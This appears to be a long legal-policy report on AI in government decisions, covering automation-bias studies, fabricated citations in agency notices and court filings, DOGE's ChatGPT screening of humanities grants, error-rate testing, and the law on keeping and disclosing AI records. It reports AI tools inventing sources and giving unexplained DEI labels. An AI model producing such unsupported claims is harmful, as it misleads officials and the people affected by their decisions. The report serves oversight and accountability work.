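Experienced officials can catch errors when they have other information. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a technical fault had produced some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones, although they did not know about the fault. They had the caller's account and the family's records, while Fox had no comparable information about the grants.

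People seem worse at noticing bias. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports an experiment in which 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy made hiring or lending decisions with AI advice. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as a fair one. Their task resembled the officer's, though they were not officials, and a single biased recommendation gave them little reason to be suspicious.

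Fluent text from a language model can mislead trained people too. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six cases to diagnose with advice from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the advice on three cases contained deliberate errors. Those doctors scored 73.3 per cent on average, against 84.9 per cent for the others, although all 44 had taken a course on using AI. The size of the effect is uncertain with so few participants. But doctors have more training in checking a diagnosis than most officials have in checking a draft letter, so officials may be misled at least as easily.

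Much of the evidence about military decisions comes from civilians in simulations. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with help from a human or an AI system. People who knew least about AI were slightly reluctant to trust it, while those who knew a little more trusted it too much. This excess trust levelled off among people who knew more still. A short training course could therefore make some staff trust AI more without making them better at spotting its errors.

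In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook et al., 2024), participants identified images as enemies or civilians, decided whether to fire, and then heard a robot's opinion. The robot disagreed at random, yet participants reversed their decisions in most of the cases where it disagreed, and their accuracy fell substantially. Real commanders have more training, more information and much more at stake, so the figures do not transfer directly to them.

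An older experiment, *Target Cueing in Visual Search* (Yeh, Wickens and Seagull, 1999), did use military personnel. A small group searched for targets in a landscape, using a display that sometimes marked where to look. The marks helped them find expected targets but drew their attention away from unexpected ones. In Case B, the commander could easily miss the clinic in the same way, because the model's rationale directs attention to the lorries and crates.

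None of these experiments measures how often officials sign AI drafts without thinking, but they do suggest that a review is likely to work when the reviewer has independent information and has formed a view before seeing the advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested a version of this by making some of their 199 participants either decide before seeing the AI's recommendation, wait for it, or ask for it. These participants followed wrong advice less often than people who simply received a recommendation with an explanation, but they also liked the designs less.

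The council could apply this result with little extra work by having the officer read the therapist's assessment and the woman's account, then write down her own number of hours before opening the model's draft. If she had written 32 and the draft gave 25, she would have to find out why they differed before she signed. In Case B, the commander could list what an attack would require before reading the rationale, and would then be more likely to notice that the rationale does not mention the clinic.

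## Using AI output as evidence: accuracy, invented sources and untested tools

The specific letter in Case A relies on a count that the woman needed help on 9 days in 12 weeks. Suppose the model miscounted and the care workers' notes record 29. She would then need help on two or three days a week, and the 6 hours left for washing, dressing and meals would be too few. The letter is still clear, and the officer may have believed it and adopted it after proper thought, but the council has cut her care because of a wrong number.

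English courts can set aside a decision for a mistake like this. Under *E v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2004), the mistake must concern a fact anyone can verify, the person affected must not be responsible for it, and it must have played a material part in the reasoning. The miscount qualifies because anyone can count the entries, but a disagreement about whether her mobility has improved probably does not. American courts can address similar errors under *State Farm*, which bars an agency from giving an explanation that contradicts its evidence.

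The 25-hour figure is harder to check than the count of bad days, because no document in the file contains it. If the council relies on the figure because the model produced it, the council needs a reason to trust the model.

### What American courts ask of computer models

Federal agencies have relied on computer forecasts for decades, and the appeals court in Washington has decided most of the important cases. In *Sierra Club v. Costle* (1981), the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had limited sulphur dioxide from new coal-fired power stations, partly because of a model that forecast costs and emissions up to 1995. The court upheld the limits. It would accept such models if the agency published its assumptions and data, considered comments on them and admitted its uncertainties, and if responsibility for the policy stayed "with the agency rather than the computer".

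The court has since asked agencies to explain a model's assumptions and method, and to defend the model when someone challenges it. Three later cases show what can go wrong:

- In *Chemical Manufacturers Association v. EPA* (1994), the EPA had used a general model of how gases spread to classify a chemical that is solid at ordinary outdoor temperatures. The court found no rational relationship between the model and the chemical.
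- In *Appalachian Power v. EPA* (2001), power stations in some states were already running more in 1998 than the EPA's model had forecast for 2007. The court sent the forecasts back for an explanation, and in 2004 it accepted the one the EPA gave.
- In *Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association v. FMCSA* (2007), a road-safety agency had let lorry drivers work 11 hours at the wheel instead of 10. It disclosed the method behind its crash-risk model too late for anyone to comment, and did not explain an important step. The court struck down the longer limit.

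Judges usually defer to an agency that has explained its technical choices, and they do not expect its model to be perfect. None of these cases involved a language model, but their tests apply fairly well to one. An agency can disclose which model it used, what instructions and documents it gave the model, and how often the model was wrong on similar material. It cannot explain what each of the billions of numbers inside the model does, but courts have not demanded that much detail about older software either.

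These cases matter only if the agency treats the output as evidence. If a model only drafts a paragraph about a study that officials have read, the study is the evidence. But officials are relying on the model for a fact if they accept from its output that a study exists or that a grant relates to DEI.

### Hennepin County v. HHS

In August 2026 a federal court in Washington considered official documents that cited studies nobody could find. Congress has funded local projects to reduce teenage pregnancy since 2010, and reserves three-quarters of the grant money for replicating programmes "proven effective through rigorous evaluation". In June 2026 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published new terms for applicants, which required every project to promote abstinence and "body literacy", by which it meant knowing how a healthy body works. HHS also cancelled existing grants.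 Hennepin County in Minnesota, King County in Washington state and two non-profit organisations sued.

The notices cited seven articles. Kate Talmor, one of the plaintiffs' lawyers, searched for each and could not find five as cited. The plaintiffs' opening brief, Public Citizen's *Mem in Support of 705 stay* (2026), describes several different defects.

| Articles | What was wrong | What would have exposed it |
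|---|---|---|
| Two | The article apparently does not exist | Searching for the title |
| Three | The author had published an article with a similar title in a different journal | Looking in the cited journal |
| Two of those three | Even the real article did not support the claim | Reading the article |
| The remaining two | The plaintiffs did not challenge them | |

HHS cited one article for a claim about "adolescent sexual decision-making", but the closest real article was about sexually transmitted infections among adults with several partners. It cited another for the claim that girls taught body literacy are more likely to remain abstinent, but the closest real article reviewed family planning methods based on tracking fertility. If HHS had given the correct titles and journals, software that checks only whether a source exists would have passed both citations.

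In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2026), Judge Christopher Cooper observed that the studies seemed not to exist or not to support the claims, which he called "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". He was describing what such errors look like and did not find that HHS had used AI. The plaintiffs had no direct evidence of how HHS wrote the notices and argued only that AI use was a reasonable inference from the errors. The government's lawyers had offered no defence of the citations, as Hennepin County's *Plaintiffs Reply re Motion for Stay and Preliminary Injunction* (2026) pointed out.

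The inference is plausible because language models often combine a real author with a title and journal that merely sound right, but people also copy references they have not read. A 2025 HHS report on children's health raised the same doubt. According to BioSpace's *Fake Citations Plague RFK Jr.’s MAHA Report*, Ivan Oransky of the watchdog site Retraction Watch thought the report's errors were characteristic of AI but did not know whether anyone had used AI to write it. The White House blamed "formatting issues", and HHS removed the non-existent references.

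An agency cannot support a factual claim with a source that does not exist, so it makes little difference to whether the notices are lawful who or what invented a study. The source of the error matters more to someone deciding what else to check. The rest of the document may be sound if an employee mistyped one reference, but every factual statement is suspect if a model wrote the whole document and nobody checked it.

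### How much the citations mattered

Cooper granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order for which the plaintiffs had to show that they would probably win. He thought they would probably win because the policy was arbitrary and capricious for three groups of reasons.

The terms were too vague because HHS had not defined "DEI", "gender ideology" or the "normalization" of teenage sexual activity. Parts of the policy also contradicted the evidence, ignored obvious problems or served aims that Congress had not chosen. For instance, HHS required body literacy in projects that were supposed to repeat proven programmes, even though it acknowledged a "near absence" of body-literacy standards nationwide. HHS also cut the length of grants from five years to two without acknowledging the change of course, although it had previously considered a shorter period too short.

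The citations were one point within the second group and took up a few lines of a 61-page opinion. If HHS had replaced all five with real studies, the terms would still have been vague and the policy change unexplained. At the hearing, the government's lawyer suggested that not every programme would have to cover abstinence or body literacy. Cooper rejected this as an after-the-fact reason because the notices required both.

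The case is therefore weak authority that invented sources alone can defeat a policy. American courts must also overlook errors that caused no prejudice, so one false reference beside four sound studies might not matter. But if an invented study is the only support for a necessary fact, the agency has no evidence for that fact, and *State Farm* should be enough to decide such a case.

In his *Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, Cooper barred HHS from carrying out the policy until a final ruling. He did not restore the cancelled grants, because it was unclear whether his court or the one that hears contract claims had the power to do so. Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026) reports that the government had filed no notice of appeal by 1 September. The dispute has since shifted to who receives the money. Fitzgerald's *Minn. county alleges federal administration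 illegally awarded teen pregnancy prevention funds* (2026) reported in October that Hennepin County alleges the government illegally awarded funds to a contractor linked to President Trump, with unusual haste and out of public view.

### Invented authorities in India and Britain

The Bombay High Court decided a simpler case, *KMG Wires v. National Faceless Assessment Centre*, in 2025. The company had declared an income of about 31 million rupees, and a tax officer assessed it at about 279 million. For one part of the increase, the officer relied on three court decisions that did not exist. The officer also overlooked a supplier's reply that supported the company. The judges quashed the assessment and ordered a fresh one. They warned officials who decide people's rights to verify whatever AI gives them before using it. But like Cooper, they did not establish how the false decisions got into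 the assessment.

In late 2025 a safety committee in Birmingham, England, barred supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match against Aston Villa. The committee relied on a police report that mentioned an earlier Maccabi match against West Ham, which had never taken place. The chief constable first told MPs that his force did not use AI. In January 2026 he corrected this, saying the match had come from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. The error was easier to disprove than most false intelligence because West Ham could be asked whether the match had happened.

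### Drafting federal rules with AI

American agencies have considered using AI for far more than references. In 2025 DOGE proposed using a language model to rescind half of all federal regulations, according to *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026). In January 2026 the investigative newsroom ProPublica reported, based on internal records and interviews with six employees, that the Department of Transportation planned to use Google's Gemini to write regulations.

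According to Undark (2026), which republished the report, the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, wanted to go from an idea to a complete draft ready for White House review in 30 days. He thought Gemini should take no more than 20 minutes to draft a rule, and he wanted rules that were "good enough". *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* (Ascher, 2026) criticises the department's apparent belief that AI could do 80 to 90 per cent of the work.

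Speed alone is a poor objection. If engineers have already compared three brake designs and chosen one, a model that writes up their work in 20 minutes saves time without weakening the analysis. One employee remembered a more worrying remark from the demonstration, that most of the text in a rule's preamble is "word salad". The preamble is where an agency explains a rule and answers the public's comments, so it is the first place a court looks for the agency's reasons. An agency that regards this text as padding is unlikely to check it carefully.

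The uses reported by August were more modest. SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses generative AI to judge whether each public comment supports a proposed rule, opposes it or is neutral. The Department of Transportation uses AI agents to sort comments by category and sentiment. Former officials warned that courts might overturn rules made with such tools.

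Sorting comments by sentiment is fairly safe if officials use it only to decide what to read first. But an agency has to answer significant comments, and counting supporters does not identify them. Suppose 50,000 people send the same letter opposing a rule, and one engineer supports it but mentions that a part it requires fails below minus 20 degrees. The tool could classify all 50,001 comments correctly, and the agency could still fail to answer the engineer's. Failing to answer a significant comment was probably the EPA's mistake in *Ohio v EPA*.

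### Narrow tools and general chatbots

In The Regulatory Review's *Administrative Law and AI's Overconfidence*, Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that an agency can rely on an AI tool it has validated, meaning tested and shown to do the job. Validation is easiest for a narrow tool with a repeatable task, because the agency can compare the tool's results with real outcomes or human decisions. He also thinks that an agency that deliberately ignored a tool proven better than its staff would almost certainly be acting arbitrarily.

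He thinks general chatbots are different when the decision is unique. He asked ChatGPT whether the EPA should tighten its limit on ozone, and it recommended lowering the limit from 70 parts per billion to 60. Nobody can test that answer by counting how often the model chooses the right ozone limit, because there is only one limit to set. The EPA would still have to study the health evidence, compare alternatives and explain its choice.

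His example is a tool that DOGE used to look for health contracts the Department of Veterans Affairs could cancel. Staff asked a language model which contracts were not "directly supporting patient care", and the model flagged some that supplied essential safety equipment. The programmer later said he would never recommend that anyone run his code "and do what it says".

Part of Coglianese's reasoning is out of date. He contrasts predicting words with comparing the consequences of different policies, but current models can search for studies, run calculations and set out the costs of several options. An agency could have one prepare much of the analysis he wants. His legal conclusion still holds, because the agency would have to put that analysis in the record and defend it, and the public could then test the calculations.

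Validating tasks would also be more useful than validating kinds of tool. The gas model in *Chemical Manufacturers* was a narrow tool, and it failed because the EPA applied it to a solid. A general language model can do a narrow task, and a council could test how accurately it counts the bad days in a care file. The council couldn't test the same model's choice of 25 hours this way, because there is no correct answer to compare it with.

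### Measured error rates

The argument for AI drafting is that hurried staff also make mistakes. More recent test results have been more favourable to AI, but the tests differ too much to form a single trend. In early 2024 the Australian Securities and Investments Commission had its staff and Meta's Llama 2 summarise submissions to a parliamentary inquiry. Assessors who did not know which summaries came from AI scored the staff's summaries at 81 per cent and the model's at 47 per cent.

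*Hallucination-Free?* (2025), by Magesh and colleagues at Stanford, reports that commercial legal research tools from 2024 gave false or misleadingly sourced answers to between 17 and 33 per cent of test questions, although they searched real legal databases. In October 2025 the testing company Vals AI reported that four AI products scored between 74 and 78 per cent overall on 200 questions about American law, while lawyers working without AI scored 69 per cent.

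All of these systems are older than the best models of late 2026, so the figures probably overstate current error rates. Drafting a care letter is also easier in some ways than legal research, because the officer already has the documents and the model does not have to find them. None of the tests measured how often a model misreports a care file, so a council would need to measure this itself.

Small error rates add up over many letters. Suppose a council sends 5,000 letters a year, each with 12 factual statements, and errors occur independently.

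| Who prepares the letter | Errors per 100 statements | Letters with at least one error |
|---|---|---|
| A hurried officer | 3 | About 1,530 |
| A model, with no check | 1 | About 570 |
| A model, with an officer who catches four errors in five | 0.2 | About 120 |

On these invented figures, the council should use the model despite its mistakes, but check its letters before sending them. Checking 12 statements takes a few minutes if each one cites its source document and page. The last row assumes that the officer opens those pages, and she may do so less often as the model improves, because she will find fewer errors.

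To estimate the model's error rate, the council could have two experienced officers count the bad days in 200 past files and compare their counts with the model's. Even if the model made no mistakes in those files, its true error rate could still be as high as about 1.5 per cent. Showing that the rate is below 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 files without a mistake. The test should include files with handwritten notes or long gaps if the council receives many of them. The council would have to repeat the test when the supplier changed the model.

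The force in Case B would find this much harder. It could test whether the model recognises lorries, because people can look at the same images. But to learn how often the model is right about weapons stores, the force would have to find out what was inside each building the model nominated. Troops may search some of them, but others will be behind enemy lines or destroyed. If staff count a nomination as correct unless someone disproves it, the model's record will look better than it is, because a wrongly nominated warehouse that is destroyed and never visited won't be counted as a mistake.

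## What the law requires to be recorded and disclosed

The woman in Case A needs the care workers' notes to prove that a model miscounted her bad days. She also needs the model's output, and some evidence of what the officer did with it, to prove that the officer relied on the miscount. She can count on getting these only if the law requires someone to create the records, keep them and show them to her. Many laws impose only one or two of these three duties.

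### The American administrative record

In the leading American case, Transportation Secretary John Volpe approved federal money for a six-lane motorway through a Memphis park, although the law allowed him to use parkland only if there was no "feasible and prudent" alternative. He did not explain why none existed. When residents sued, the government defended the decision with affidavits written for the lawsuit.

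In *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), the Supreme Court refused to rely on the affidavits because they contained reasons given after the fact. It told the trial judge to review the "full administrative record that was before the Secretary" when he made his decision. If that record did not reveal the reasons, the judge could question the officials. After a long hearing, the judge returned the decision to Secretary Volpe. In 1973 Volpe could not find that the alternatives were unsuitable, and the motorway never crossed the park.

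Courts now define the administrative record as everything that agency decision-makers "directly or indirectly considered". The word "indirectly" covers material that staff used but the senior official never opened. The agency assembles the record itself, and judges presume it did so properly unless a challenger has concrete evidence of a gap. This presumption is a problem when staff use a chatbot, because outsiders who don't know they used one have no reason to complain that its answers are missing.

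### The first 27 documents in the humanities-grant case

The government first produced 27 documents, all from the NEH, to explain why it had cancelled the humanities grants. According to McMahon, they did not show how the grants were selected, who applied the criteria or what information those people reviewed.

The plaintiffs could prove that material was missing, partly because the documents referred to it. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse mentions a spreadsheet that officials had edited together, and email attachments that the final approvals were based on. On 18 December 2025 McMahon held that the record was incomplete and ordered the government to produce more. Four days later, in *The Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (2025), she found that the government had not reviewed the relevant files in good faith. She told it to search the files of every agency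 and person involved in the cancellations, including DOGE, and to include texts sent on "any messaging application whatsoever". Four officials had to testify by the end of January.

The government then produced about 3,700 more documents, which revealed two methods of choosing grants. Before his first meeting with the NEH's leaders, Justin Fox of DOGE searched grant descriptions for terms such as "gay", "indigenous", "melting pot" and "equality". He called these terms "Detection Codes" and sorted the results into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". The American Council of Learned Societies' *Plaintiffs' Statement of Undisputed Material Facts* (2026) adds that his list did not include "white" or "heterosexual".

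The second method was the ChatGPT prompt. Fox asked ChatGPT the same question about each of 1,162 grants, and a spreadsheet contained the question and the answers. When asked about a grant for a history of how the plastics industry had persuaded cities to change their building codes, ChatGPT answered yes, summarised the project and added "#DEI", without naming any connection between the project and DEI.

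Fox merged these answers with the NEH staff's own ratings into a list of 1,057 grants marked as DEI. Each entry in the "DEI Rationale" column was either ChatGPT's answer or a note that the NEH had identified the DEI connection. Nothing in the column indicated that software had written some of the entries.

Nobody could have understood the case from the first production. The exhibit numbers suggest it already included an email in which Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chair, mentioned the "DEI Rationale" column, but a reader would naturally have assumed a person had written the rationales. Even an honest affidavit from McDonald would not have mentioned ChatGPT.

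The new documents also changed the legal result. In July 2025, on the limited evidence then available, McMahon held that the plaintiffs had not shown they were likely to win their argument that DOGE lacked authority over the grants. In May 2026 they won on that point and on equal protection, a claim they had added only after seeing the new documents.

Other challengers may find it harder to get this evidence. Law & Crime's *'Not optional or negotiable'* quotes McMahon's earlier ruling that this was primarily a First Amendment lawsuit, "as to which discovery is entirely appropriate". Someone who argued only that a decision was arbitrary would normally be limited to the administrative record unless they first proved a gap in it.

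### Prompts, drafts and reasoning traces

An output belongs in the record if an official relied on it. The prompt should usually go in as well, because the output may make little sense without it. McDonald read the rationales without seeing the prompt, so he could not know that Fox had asked whether each project related "at all" to DEI.

The documents that a model processed belong in the record too. If a model summarises 400 public comments and the official reads only the summary, she has considered the comments indirectly, just as she would have if her staff had summarised them. If the comments were left out, an agency could shrink its record by using software to summarise documents.

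Agencies usually leave human drafts out of the record, and they should leave out most rejected AI drafts too. But they should include a draft if it contains evidence or analysis that counted against the decision. For example, an official might ask for reasons to refuse an application, receive a draft explaining that the applicant qualifies, and ask again until the model writes reasons to refuse. She would have considered the first draft even though she rejected it, and it may be the best evidence that she ignored something important.

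Reasoning traces, the stored text of a model's chain of thought, are the hardest to classify. If the official never opened the trace, it is difficult to say she considered it, and the model is not an agency decision-maker. But an agency that relies on a computer forecast must explain its method, and the trace resembles an analyst's worksheet. The better view is that the trace belongs in the record if the agency used the output as evidence and had access to the trace. A court should not treat it as a full account of the method, however, because it may omit what led the model to its answer, and some suppliers give customers only a summary of the trace.

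For new regulations, the public can ask for this material before the agency decides. Ascher argues in *Seeking Disclosure of AI Usage in Agency Rulemaking* that agencies already have to disclose the critical facts, data and assumptions behind a proposed rule. His organisation asked the federal personnel office whether it had used AI on a proposed rule about civil servants and, if so, to disclose the prompts, the outputs and the staff's checks. He concedes that the law may not cover uses that add no facts to a rule, such as correcting its grammar. Asking AI to estimate how many employees the rule will affect would add facts.

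### Whether a chat with a machine is privileged

The deliberative-process privilege often lets American agencies withhold advice and discussion that preceded a decision. In *Amara Emuwa v. DHS* (2024), the appeals court repeated the usual justification, that officials will not speak candidly if any remark might later be disclosed.

This justification gives little reason to withhold what a model wrote, since a model has no career to protect and will not soften its advice because a judge might read it. It gives more reason to withhold what the official typed. If she writes, "I think the director's plan is unlawful, but find me the best arguments for it", she reveals her own view, and she might not ask if she expected the question to become public. The agency could black out her remark and release the answer, unless the answer repeats the remark.

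Under the Freedom of Information Act, the federal law that lets anyone request agency documents, this exemption protects only communications within or between agencies. Courts have extended it to some outside consultants, but they disagree about which ones (Miller 2024). One appeals court asks whether the consultant works like an employee with no interest of its own, while another asks whether the consultant's interests are necessarily opposed to the agency's. The company behind a chatbot has no obvious stake in a grant for concert recordings, but it would have one in a rule about AI. Since 2016, agencies have also had to show that releasing the specific document would harm future discussions, which should be difficult for most machine-written text.

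An agency also loses the privilege for reasoning it adopts as its own. If an official signs an AI draft as the reasons for a decision, the agency cannot withhold those reasons as internal advice.

A rule about what belongs in the administrative record may matter more than the privilege. In *Oceana v. Ross* (2019), the federal appeals court in Washington held that deliberative documents are not part of the record, so an agency need not list the ones it leaves out. Under that ruling, an agency could classify a chatbot exchange as deliberative and omit it without telling anyone that it exists.

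The humanities-grant plaintiffs did receive a list of about 400 entries, and negotiation reduced the dispute to 96 documents. In *The Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (2026), McMahon ordered the government to hand over all 96. She held that the government cannot use the deliberative privilege to hide its reasoning when the lawsuit is about why it acted. Some of the documents were not deliberative, including an email about how to process two applications that DOGE had overlooked. The documents were messages between people, so her ruling does not settle how the privilege applies to a chatbot.

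### Records law

The US Federal Records Act requires agencies to create and preserve adequate documentation of their decisions. Under the National Archives' August 2026 *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, AI prompts and outputs are likely to become federal records if staff save them in an agency system and use them for official business. Using an AI tool does not in itself create a record, and search results that nobody uses are probably not records.

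Fox's spreadsheets would almost certainly qualify as records, because he circulated them and officials used them to choose grants. It is less certain that a chat in a browser window would qualify. According to the guidance, an agency has not necessarily "received" information that stays on a supplier's platform, so an employee's choice not to save a chat could affect whether it becomes a record. The guidance partly limits this problem, because material can also be a record if the agency needs to keep it for legal reasons, regardless of its existing policies.

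The rules on destruction leave a larger gap, because an agency may destroy an "intermediary" record, one that staff used to make a later record, as soon as the later one exists. If DOGE had deleted ChatGPT's answers after copying them into the final list, it might have complied with this rule, and the prompt would have been gone a month before the first lawsuit. The guidance does not cover the separate duty to preserve evidence when a lawsuit is likely, which should have applied to cancellations on this scale. National Law Review's *Is AI-Generated Content Discoverable?* (2026) tells companies that courts treat relevant prompts, outputs and activity logs as evidence that an opponent can demand.

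Enforcement is also weak. The American Folklore Society's *ACLS, AHA, and MLA File Motion for Summary Judgment* reports the plaintiffs' allegation that DOGE and NEH staff broke the Act by using Signal, a messaging app that can delete messages automatically, to discuss their work. Members of the public can rarely sue over such a breach.

Agencies can also create misleading records by requiring written reasons only when staff reject an AI tool's advice. The Center for Progressive Reform's *FAR from the APA* describes SweetREX, an AI tool that DOGE used to review more than a thousand sections of federal housing regulations. Staff had to justify any disagreement with its recommendations in writing. This discourages disagreement, and it may leave no record of the cases where staff followed the advice.

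### Requests for chatbot logs

Freedom-of-information laws let people ask for existing documents, but officials disagree about whether chatbot logs are covered. In 2025 somebody asked a local government in Kentucky for its employees' ChatGPT history. The Kentucky Attorney General's *25-ORD-365* compared such chats with preliminary drafts and notes, which Kentucky officials may keep or destroy as they like. That year, journalists obtained thousands of pages of ChatGPT conversations from two cities in Washington state. New Scientist also used Britain's Freedom of Information Act to obtain the ChatGPT history of Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, who had asked it which podcasts to appear on.

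The Kentucky comparison works for brainstorming but is less convincing if an official copies the answer into a decision, because the text is then no longer preliminary.

An authority may also be unable to find the records it must disclose. In FedScoop's *Generative AI could raise questions for federal records laws*, an expert asked whether agencies could search records held in an AI company's systems. A council that rents a model needs to settle this in the contract. The woman in Case A should make a data-protection request rather than a freedom-of-information request, which is a poor way to get one's own care file.

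### Europe's logging rules and Britain's register

Article 12 of the EU AI Act will require high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their life. Article 19 requires the provider, usually the developer, to keep the logs under its control for at least six months. Article 26 requires the same of the deployer, such as a council. Other laws can change that period.

All three articles are among the postponed rules, so they will apply to systems like the one in Case A from 2 December 2027 at the earliest. The Act excludes purely military systems, so it would never require a force in Case B to keep these logs.

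Even after 2027, the logs may not help the woman much. Article 12 specifies their minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. Those logs must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified it. For a care system, the article does not expressly require the logs to include the prompt or the recommendation. A supplier might argue that a time, a file number and the word "completed" are enough, but that reading is doubtful because the logs must be useful for monitoring the system.

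Six months is also a short time to keep logs of a decision that the council reviews once a year. The council could delete this year's logs before her next review, when she might first notice a pattern. Regulators can demand logs, but these articles give her no right to see them, so she would have to use her right of access under the GDPR or ask for an explanation under Article 86.

Since 2024, British government policy has required central departments to publish a record under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard for each algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions about the public or interacts directly with the public. The record describes the tool's purpose, data, risks and human oversight. Compliance was slow at first, and a parliamentary committee counted only 33 published records in January 2025. Councils can choose whether to use the standard.

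American federal agencies have a comparable duty, which Public Citizen traces to a 2022 law requiring inventories of current and planned AI uses. A grant-holder could learn from such an inventory that an agency uses ChatGPT, and so know to ask for the prompts, which the inventory would not contain.

### Strikes and military AI

American forces write a great deal down before a planned strike, and the Federal Records Act applies to the Pentagon's target files just as it does to civilian agencies' files. A model's recommendation that commanders rely on is therefore likely to be a federal record, though probably a classified one.

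Other duties begin only after something has gone wrong. The Pentagon's Directive 2311.01 (2020) requires personnel to report possible war crimes if the information is credible. Instruction 3000.17 (2023) is broader and requires commands to assess reports of civilian harm even if nobody suspects a crime. If nobody reports the harm, the command may never create an assessment.

The rules on military AI mostly concern how a force builds and tests a system. The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 calls for autonomous weapons whose technology and data sources the relevant personnel can audit. Britain's JSP 936, a 2024 directive on dependable AI in defence, also focuses on how teams develop, test and govern systems. Neither directive specifies what a commander must save from each recommendation. The US Senate committee's proposal on target records would partly fill that gap.

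A duty to keep evidence is of little use if nobody can find the evidence later. In 2015 Dutch aircraft bombed an Islamic State bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq, and the explosives inside blew up and killed at least 70 civilians. The Dutch defence ministry believed the aircraft's video no longer existed, but it found a copy in 2025, soon after an official commission published its report on the attack. Also in 2025, the Pentagon's inspector general examined messages about strikes in Yemen that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had sent on Signal. Some had been set to disappear, so the inspector general relied partly on the text published by The Atlantic.

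Outsiders usually see only summaries. A 2017 law made the Pentagon send Congress a yearly report on civilian casualties, but the report can have a classified annex and does not have to include the target files.

### Where a duty is missing

| Source of the duty | Create | Keep | Show |
|---|---|---|---|
| US court review of agencies | Indirectly: an agency with no record of its reasons may lose | Yes, once a lawsuit is likely | To the court and the challenger, often without deliberative material |
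| US Federal Records Act | Yes, for decisions | Yes, but staff may soon destroy intermediary records | No |
| Freedom-of-information laws | No | Little before a request arrives | Yes, with exemptions |
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Yes, from December 2027 for systems like Case A's | At least six months | To regulators |
| UK transparency standard | A description of the tool, not of each decision | An entry in a public register | To everyone |
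| US military rules | Target files, and assessments after reports of harm | Yes, under records law | Mainly to superiors, investigators and Congress |

In an English version of Case A, the woman's main problem would be that the council might never save the evidence. The Care Act 2014 entitles her to a written assessment and care plan, but it does not mention the figure a model first proposed or the drafts an officer discarded. If the council keeps them, she can probably get them through a data-protection request.

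In Case B the force probably has the drone images, the intercepted call and the rationale on file, but it has no general duty to show them to the clinic. Even an investigator with access to the whole file might not be able to tell whether the commander opened the images before approving the attack, because none of these rules expressly requires the force to record that.

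## What a record must contain for an AI-assisted decision to be tested

A judge, ombudsman or military investigator who doubts an AI-assisted decision needs to know what information was available, what the model recommended, what the official added and what drove the result. Existing record-keeping duties are seldom this detailed, and *Agentic process evidence* (2026) notes that the EU AI Act sets no format for recording a session with an AI agent. The reviewer's questions are a more useful starting point for deciding what a record must contain.

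| What the reviewer asks | What the council should keep in Case A | What it might reveal |
|---|---|---|
| What information was available? | The whole file as it stood that day, and a list of the passages the model received | The model never received the page on which the therapist wrote "exhausted afterwards" |
| What did the model recommend? | Every output with its time, including discarded ones | The first draft gave 34 hours and the second gave 25 |
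| What drove the recommendation? | Standing instructions, the officer's prompts, the exact model version and settings, and any reasoning trace | The officer typed "I was thinking of about 25 hours" between the two drafts |
| What did the officer add? | The documents she opened and when, her edits, and her own statement of why she adopted the draft | She read the assessment, phoned the therapist and rewrote one paragraph |

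The list of passages given to the model matters because many systems search a long file and supply only the parts that look relevant. Without the list, a reviewer cannot tell whether the model received the therapist's remark and ignored it or never received it. The reasoning trace is worth keeping as a source of leads, but it is not a full explanation.

### The reviewability framework

The best-known general scheme for such records comes from Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*. The three Cambridge researchers borrowed its approach from English administrative law, in which judges mostly examine how an official reached a decision and leave its merits alone. They thought researchers had concentrated too much on explaining models, when many faults begin with the people who choose, build and use them. Their framework divides the process into four stages and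 twelve steps:

- Commissioning covers defining the problem, assessing the likely impact and procurement. The council's papers might show whether it bought the model to save officers' time or to reduce the care budget.
- Model building covers collecting data, preparing it, training and testing. These records might show that the model learned from decisions made during a year of cuts.
- Decision-making covers deployment, use and consequences, and includes everything in the table above.
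- Investigation covers audits and disclosure.

Cobbe and colleagues want organisations to record what actually happens, because written procedures often differ from daily practice. A manual that tells officers to read the whole file is poor evidence that a particular officer read it. They also say the recorded information should be relevant to the person reviewing the decision, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible. They left the format of the records to later work.

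Some of that work concerns the order of events. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a dated, tamper-evident ledger that links each technical change to the person who approved it. In one of its invented scenarios, an AI tool drafts doctors' notes, and a hospital group finds that patients with abnormal results are getting late follow-up. Its safety staff need to know which version and prompt template were in use, and how often doctors accepted the draft almost unchanged. The woman in Case A would want to know how often the officer who handled her review did the same.

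*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo 2026) proposes adding a "Model and System Dossier" to the American administrative record. The dossier would describe the system's purpose, test results, known failures and change log, name the responsible officials, and address whether human reviewers use their discretion in practice. An agency could reuse one dossier for thousands of decisions, so each case file would need only the details of that case. If an update substantially changed the results or the factors behind them, the agency would have to revise the dossier and give notice.

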